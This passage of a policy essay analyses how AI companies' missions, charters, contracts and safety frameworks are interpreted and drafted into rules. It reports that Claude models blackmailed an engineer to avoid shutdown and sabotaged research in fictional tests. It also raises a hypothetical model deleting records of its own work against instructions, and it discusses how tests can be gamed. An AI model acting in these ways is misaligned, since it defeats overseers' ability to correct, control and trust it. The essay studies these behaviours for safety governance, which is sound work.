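He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by telling the judges how to read a rule. They adapted 12 methods from American legal practice, such as keeping to the literal words or reading broadly to serve the rule's purpose. On each of the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no method. But only a few of the methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit, perhaps because it has so little literal content.

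They also had AI models reword five disputed rules. A single judge model applied each version to 5,000 conversations, using each of the 12 methods. The score is 0 if every method leads to the same verdict and 1 if the methods split evenly. The table shows three of the rules.

| Original: the answer must… | Score | Revised: the answer must… | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |
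| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.016 |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the rule about torture seems to have changed. A correct answer to an algebra question does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule, while every reader should pass it under the revised one. The judge's verdicts became more consistent partly because the new rule requires less.

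The revised rules about humanity are no easier to apply to a disputed release, because the safety team and the product team could each claim to be reducing global risks. A rule's wording can therefore produce nearly uniform verdicts on everyday conversations without settling the teams' dispute. He et al. warn that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author intended.

The general wording of OpenAI's mission probably helped it win wider support, and a company might accept some disagreement about its mission in return for that support. But Dong and colleagues examined two large public discussions and found that vaguer statements did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This weakens the case for keeping a mission vague, though it is only indirect evidence about companies, since people who join one have already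 chosen to work under its mission.

### Training a model in the reasons

Anthropic has had more success in making a model's behaviour follow its principles. Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in tests set in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares ways to prevent this. Its main measure is Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

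| Training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The examples of advice worked best, even though they resembled the tests least and contained only about a tenth as much text as the first set of examples. Claude made them by drafting answers and then rewriting each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

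Training on the examples of advice improved scores on both the tests and a separate, broader audit, while training on cases like the tests improved only the test scores. A model that has learned the reasons for a principle can apparently apply it to situations that nobody listed in advance. This is the best experimental evidence for general principles, because a list of forbidden acts cannot cover those situations.

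The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to apply one reading of a principle more reliably once that reading has been chosen. Claude helped make that choice, because it decided in part what fitted the constitution when it rewrote the answers. The experiment does not show that general principles settle hard cases, since almost any reading of Claude's constitution forbids blackmail, and the constitution contains far more explanation than a mission does.

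### How people apply rules

In a survey experiment across 15 countries, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*) found that people tend to rely on a rule's wording when it conflicts with the rule's purpose. Lon Fuller's example of such a conflict is a truck mounted as a memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because people differed in how much their moral view of an act affected whether they thought it broke the rule. Legal experts were better at setting their moral views aside and kept closer to the text.

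The researchers also ran a game in which two players who could not communicate did better if they gave the same answer. This incentive made players rely more on the literal meaning. In all, 5,794 people took part in the studies. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that people who judge quickly are more influenced by a rule's moral purpose, while those who think analytically rely more on its text.

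Literal reading can also reduce favouritism. Ori Katz of Bar-Ilan University ran two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one side in a case swayed their decisions, but less when he told them to follow the law's plain meaning than when they considered the legislature's intention or good policy.

These results are a problem for a mission as broad as OpenAI's. "Benefit all of humanity" names no specific act, so a director who tries to read it literally will have to fall back on moral judgment, which is what varied between countries. The phrase also does little to keep a director's sympathy for colleagues or investors from influencing the decision.

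Moral judgment varies among people who train AI too. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets of human judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better. In many cases the relevant principles conflicted or did not favour either answer. People sometimes chose one answer even when every relevant principle favoured the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems a little harsh, since people who do this work typically receive few instructions.

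### From readers to directors

A board should expect at least as much disagreement as the AI judges had, because it has much less text to rely on. Directors must also forecast what a release will do, whereas the judges could see everything they needed in the conversation. But the judges worked separately, while directors can question each other, ask for more tests and compromise. Discussion could help directors reach a better answer, or it could just move them toward the chief executive's view. Directors may also hold shares or want to keep their seats, and none of these experiments measured how such interests affect the way people interpret a principle.

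A company could measure the disagreement on its own board with the method that Dong and colleagues propose. Before a meeting, each director would say separately whether the mission permits a planned release and whether it prohibits it. A director who thinks it permits the release counts as 1, one who thinks it prohibits it as 0, and one who thinks it does neither as ½. If the average is x, the disagreement score is

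4 × x × (1 − x).

On a board of seven, a split of four to three scores 0.98 and a split of six to one scores 0.49. If all seven think the mission neither permits nor prohibits the release, the score is 1, the maximum, even though they all agree. That is the right result, because a text that leaves every reader unsure does not settle the question. Averaging the scores for several past decisions would show how much the mission settles that board's decisions.

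Readers can agree with each other and still misread a text, so a low score would not mean that the board had read the mission correctly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. That seems to depart from the Model Spec, which tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes that the Model Spec has no "ground truth", or official set of correct answers, which is why researchers measure agreement instead.

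Asking an AI model what the mission requires would not establish which reading is correct. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), discussing judges who consult models, warns that a single confident reply can present one set of values as fact and hide competing readings.

A developer can train a model to prefer one reading of the principle, and can get a similar result from a board by choosing directors who already share that reading. In the hypothetical release decision, directors chosen because they count only people alive today would all vote to release now, while directors chosen because they count future people would all vote for a staged release.

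## Can the mission be written down as specific rules?

A company can write down one reading of its mission instead of choosing directors who share that reading. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, defines compliance in advance, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves it to judgment when a case arises. "Benefit all of humanity" is an unusually broad standard.

### When a rule is worth writing

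Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compares rules and standards partly by how much work each takes. A rule typically takes more work to create, because someone has to gather the information and settle the content beforehand. A standard takes more work to apply, because each person it covers has to decide what is reasonable, and a judge may have to decide again later. Which takes less work overall therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up.

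Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule takes 100 + *n* units and the standard takes 10 + 10*n*, so the rule takes less effort once there are more than 10 cases. Police apply a speed limit far more often than that. Developers rarely release a model that might cause a catastrophe, so a standard looks better there if effort is the only consideration.

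But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A court can rule after a road accident that the driver's speed was unreasonable, and other drivers can learn from the ruling. A similar ruling about an AI model would come too late if the model had already caused a catastrophe. A developer also knows better than any outsider how much it would lose from a delay, and can exaggerate that loss if the standard takes it into account.

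Some safety questions come up often, because employees run tests constantly, while a board considers a limited number of major releases. OpenAI's investigators faced a routine question of this kind in June 2026, when they advised that stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack "was not required". Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule for such frequent questions, such as one that requires tests to stop after any escape.

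Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule such as "Test every model for six months" would delay a harmless translation tool and might allow a dangerous model to be released too soon. This is a good objection to a crude rule, but a more detailed rule could set different testing periods for models with different abilities.

### The promise to help a rival

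The most specific promise in OpenAI's Charter is the stop-and-assist commitment. If a careful rival came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Although the trigger includes a number, almost every term around it needs judgment.

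| Words in the Charter | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | Whose values the rival must share |
| "safety-conscious" | Whether good policies are enough or the rival also needs a good record |
| "comes close to building AGI" | How anyone would recognise AGI, or closeness to it |
| "before we do" | Whether the rival must come close first or be likely to finish first |
| "better-than-even chance" | Whose forecast counts |
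| "typical" and "might be" | Whether OpenAI must act when the condition is met |
| "stop competing" | Whether OpenAI must stop training models, selling them, or both |
| "start assisting" | Whether it must offer advice, staff, computing power or its own models |

Suppose forecasters gave a careful rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 70% chance. The rival would meet the Charter's numerical condition, although OpenAI would probably finish first. If the rival had made the same promise, each company would have a reason to stop competing and help the other. The Charter doesn't specify who makes the forecast, so OpenAI would presumably decide, and its employees and investors would lose money if it stopped competing.

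In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI had technically met its own charter's condition for surrendering the race. According to daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the argument was based on Altman's predictions, which by then put AGI roughly two years away, and on public leaderboards, which ranked OpenAI's flagship models behind Anthropic's and Google's.

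The conclusion doesn't follow from those observations. A forecast that somebody will build AGI within two years doesn't imply that any particular rival has a better-than-even chance of doing so. Leaderboards compare today's models, and a small lead on them is weak evidence of who will build AGI. Anyone making the argument would also have to show that the leading rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Still, OpenAI could not have refuted the argument with an agreed test, because none exists.

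With several companies near the front, the promise might not achieve its purpose. If OpenAI stopped to help Anthropic, Google would still be racing. Competition authorities might also object if two large rivals agreed to stop competing.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of how it would pursue the mission, which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the stop-and-assist commitment is missing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

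This wording suits a field with many competitors better than the old promise did, because it could cover a slowdown by all of them. But it is only a prediction that such periods will come, with no trigger and no promise to stop. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the same document does not mention the old promise or explain its absence.

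However, Not For Private Gain found in September that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the old promise intact. Under its 2025 agreement with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI's company must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain takes this to mean that the company must adopt those principles. OpenAI could answer that it agreed only to publish them. The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address, so it is also debatable whether OpenAI must keep the 2025 text or may edit the page. The conditions on changing the mission do not mention the Charter.

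By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying that the five new principles guide its work. A company that publishes two sets of principles can cite whichever suits it, and an outsider can't tell from either document which takes priority. OpenAI could settle this with one sentence confirming or withdrawing the old promise.

### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft also relied on the undefined term "AGI". Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies changed the terms.

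| Date | Test for AGI | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No published test beyond the Charter's definition | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Not disclosed |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, unpublished | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel |
| April 2026 | None for the main payments and licence | Nobody |

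The $100 billion test, which The Information reported from documents OpenAI had given investors, was much more definite than the Charter's. But it still required a forecast, because it depended on the profits OpenAI's systems were *able* to earn rather than those OpenAI had already made.

If the aim was to detect AGI, the test also measured the wrong thing. A narrow system that sold advertising extremely well could pass it, and a system that outperformed people at most work but gave its services away might fail. In Richardson's terms, this was a substitution rather than a specification, because a system could satisfy the new wording without satisfying the old. The test makes more sense as a commercial term, because it protected investors who wanted their return before they lost their rights.

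The expert panel dealt with a different weakness. Declaring AGI would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. From October 2025 the panel had to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever asked the panel for a ruling.

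The companies, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried for seven years to make a contract depend on AGI. On 27 April 2026 they replaced that condition with dates. Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Dates were good enough for the contract because the companies cared mainly about money and access. OpenAI cannot use a date this way in its mission, because the mission is about what AGI does to people.

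A little over four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the company's Astra model by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he says he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He also called it "a mission concept or spiritual concept" with no contractual consequences.

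Brockman could say this with little risk because the contract with Microsoft no longer depended on it. Under the old terms, the same remark might have started a dispute. The remark could still affect the stop-and-assist commitment. If OpenAI already has AGI, no rival can build it "before we do", so the commitment has lapsed without OpenAI having to withdraw it.

Researchers could in principle test the Charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", against real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra included a score of 98% on a very hard mathematics test but no GDPval result. A high GDPval score would not have proved that Astra met the definition, since the test uses single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work. Small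 changes to the definition's wording also matter. Fortune (2026) paraphrased it as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, which a system might achieve years after it could do most of that work better than people.

### Thresholds and the models that reach them

AI developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead of the word AGI. If tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must take particular precautions. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both first published in 2023.

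OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking, high and critical. A model reaches the critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. People can argue about "many" and "well-defended", but they would be arguing about test results, and an outsider with those results could form a useful opinion without deciding how much the interests of future generations count.

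People can still disagree about what a threshold requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as high in hacking ability. Critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards meant to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it did not think this model could.

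Astra exposed a larger gap, because OpenAI's framework set the threshold for critical models but not the precautions, which OpenAI was supposed to add before any model reached that level. When Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026, OpenAI had designated Astra critical in hacking but had not updated the framework. The framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, and it still described the company's structure from before the restructuring.

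OpenAI's precautions included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. They may have been good ones, but OpenAI chose them when it already knew which model they would apply to. In August it had promised to add new safeguards to the framework, and on 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of business customers.

The threshold was useful as an alarm because it triggered OpenAI's pause in training and testing. But there were no written conditions for resuming, so the company had to rely on its own judgment about when to restart. Kaplow's account helps explain how this happens. Detailed precautions for a model that does not yet exist take a lot of work to write and may turn out to be wrong, so a company has good reason to postpone writing them. By the time the model exists, the people writing the precautions know how much money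 each week of delay will cost.

Anthropic foresaw part of this problem. In 2023 it planned to write the rules for each future level of danger by the time its models reached the level before, rather than define every level at once. It also promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model under its stricter third level of safeguards. This was a real constraint, but about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by certain employees who already had access to systems handling the model's weights.

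In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing the adjustment publicly and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

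Both companies thus wrote the product team's argument about rivals back into documents that were meant to limit its influence. The argument may be correct in a particular case, but a threshold that loosens whenever a competitor is less careful is weakest in a close race, when the developer is most tempted to hurry. A company can still choose to stop without a firm threshold, but outsiders can't know beforehand when it will.

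### Drafting a rule for the dispute over testing

The dispute over three more months of testing shows how much each kind of wording can add. The wording and numbers below are invented. Suppose that in 5 of 1,000 early test runs, the new model deleted records of its own work even though its instructions forbade it, and nobody can explain why.

| Addition | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Priority rule | The company must resolve any credible risk of severe harm before it considers the advantages of an earlier release. |
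| Threshold | Such a risk is credible if the model takes a forbidden, unexplained action in 3 or more of 1,000 test runs. |
| Named decision-maker | A safety committee applies the threshold, and no release goes ahead without its written consent. |
| Written reasons | The committee records its reasons before the release and publishes them within 30 days. |
| Outside review | An independent laboratory repeats the tests and can delay the release for up to 60 days if its results differ. |

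Both teams' proposals are acceptable under the mission alone, so whoever has the authority to decide can choose either. One chief executive could release the model now and another could wait three months, and nobody outside the company could show that either had misread the mission.

The priority rule excludes the product team's two best arguments, that users will benefit sooner and that a careless rival may take the lead. This is stricter than the mission-only duty on OpenAI's directors, which excludes investors' interests but allows both arguments. The rule narrows the dispute, but the teams can still disagree about what counts as a "credible" risk of severe harm. The product team can say that a few deleted records do not amount to one. The safety team could answer that any unexplained behaviour might hide one, but by that standard the company might never release anything.

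Five runs is above the threshold of three, so the release has to wait, but the safety team does not automatically get its three months. The release can go ahead after three weeks if engineers have traced the deletions to a mistake in the test software, while the company has to keep working on the problem if they still cannot explain the deletions after six months.

The company still had to choose three runs rather than ten, and that choice depends on how much risk is worth accepting for earlier benefits. The mission doesn't settle this, and choosing a precise number doesn't make that number right. But the company chose it before knowing which model would fail, so its sales forecast for this model could not influence the choice.

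A model can also pass by chance. If it misbehaves in 5 of every 1,000 runs on average, about one in eight batches of 1,000 runs will pass with fewer than three cases of misbehavior. If the product team can run three batches and report only the best, its chance of a pass rises to about one in three. The draft therefore needs another sentence saying that every run counts and that the company must report how many runs it did.

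The named decision-maker settles cases that the threshold does not classify clearly. Suppose that in three of the five runs, a user had asked the model to tidy up its files. The committee has to decide whether deleting the records was still forbidden. If it excludes those three runs, only two remain and the model passes. Because the rule requires written consent, the model also stays in the laboratory until the committee decides, even if the committee is slow or overworked. This addition does not ensure that the committee is competent, or stop the company from replacing members who say no.

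Writing down the reasons for the decision about tidying up lets people compare it with other decisions later. If the committee excludes such deletions for a profitable model in March and counts them against an unprofitable one in June, outsiders can ask it to explain the difference. Reasons written beforehand are also harder to adjust to fit what happened afterwards. Even careful, honest reasons can be wrong, and the committee may have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

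Outside review checks whether the company ran and counted its tests properly. Existing reviews would not have stopped the product team. Brockman told reporters that the US government had examined Astra and had nothing to change. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), that process is voluntary and expressly does not amount to clearance. The European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The independent laboratory in the draft has more power than either, since it can delay a release. It can judge whether the model passed the threshold, but it has no special authority over where the threshold should be.

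### Outdated rules and how people game them

Critics of rules argue that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good ones. One example that supports them is OpenAI's hesitation to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how they would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry". If OpenAI had turned that worry into a permanent rule, it might have held back harmless models for years.

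A review date helps only if missing it has consequences, as OpenAI's overdue annual review shows. A company could have its thresholds expire after 12 months and bar itself from releasing a new frontier model until it renews them. The product team would then want the review done on time. The company could also apply looser rules only to models it had not yet started training. Under that rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security requirements would not have covered Claude Opus 4.

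Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company can train a model on cases that resemble its tests until the model passes. Anthropic found in its own experiments that such training may improve test scores without improving behaviour elsewhere. The company can guard against this by letting the committee stop a model that has passed, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, but not approve one that has failed. The committee has to use judgment to stop a model that has passed, so the company still needs a standard for the cases its rule does not catch.

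A company can also avoid a strict rule by writing an easier one. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a developer can face penalties for breaking its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with Europe's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, not those it uses only internally. OpenAI also commits to less outside testing, saying only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

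OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep its legal obligations narrower than its ambitions. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Legislators could remove that incentive by setting minimum thresholds and precautions themselves, but they would face the drafting costs that Kaplow describes and know less than the developers about what the next model can do.
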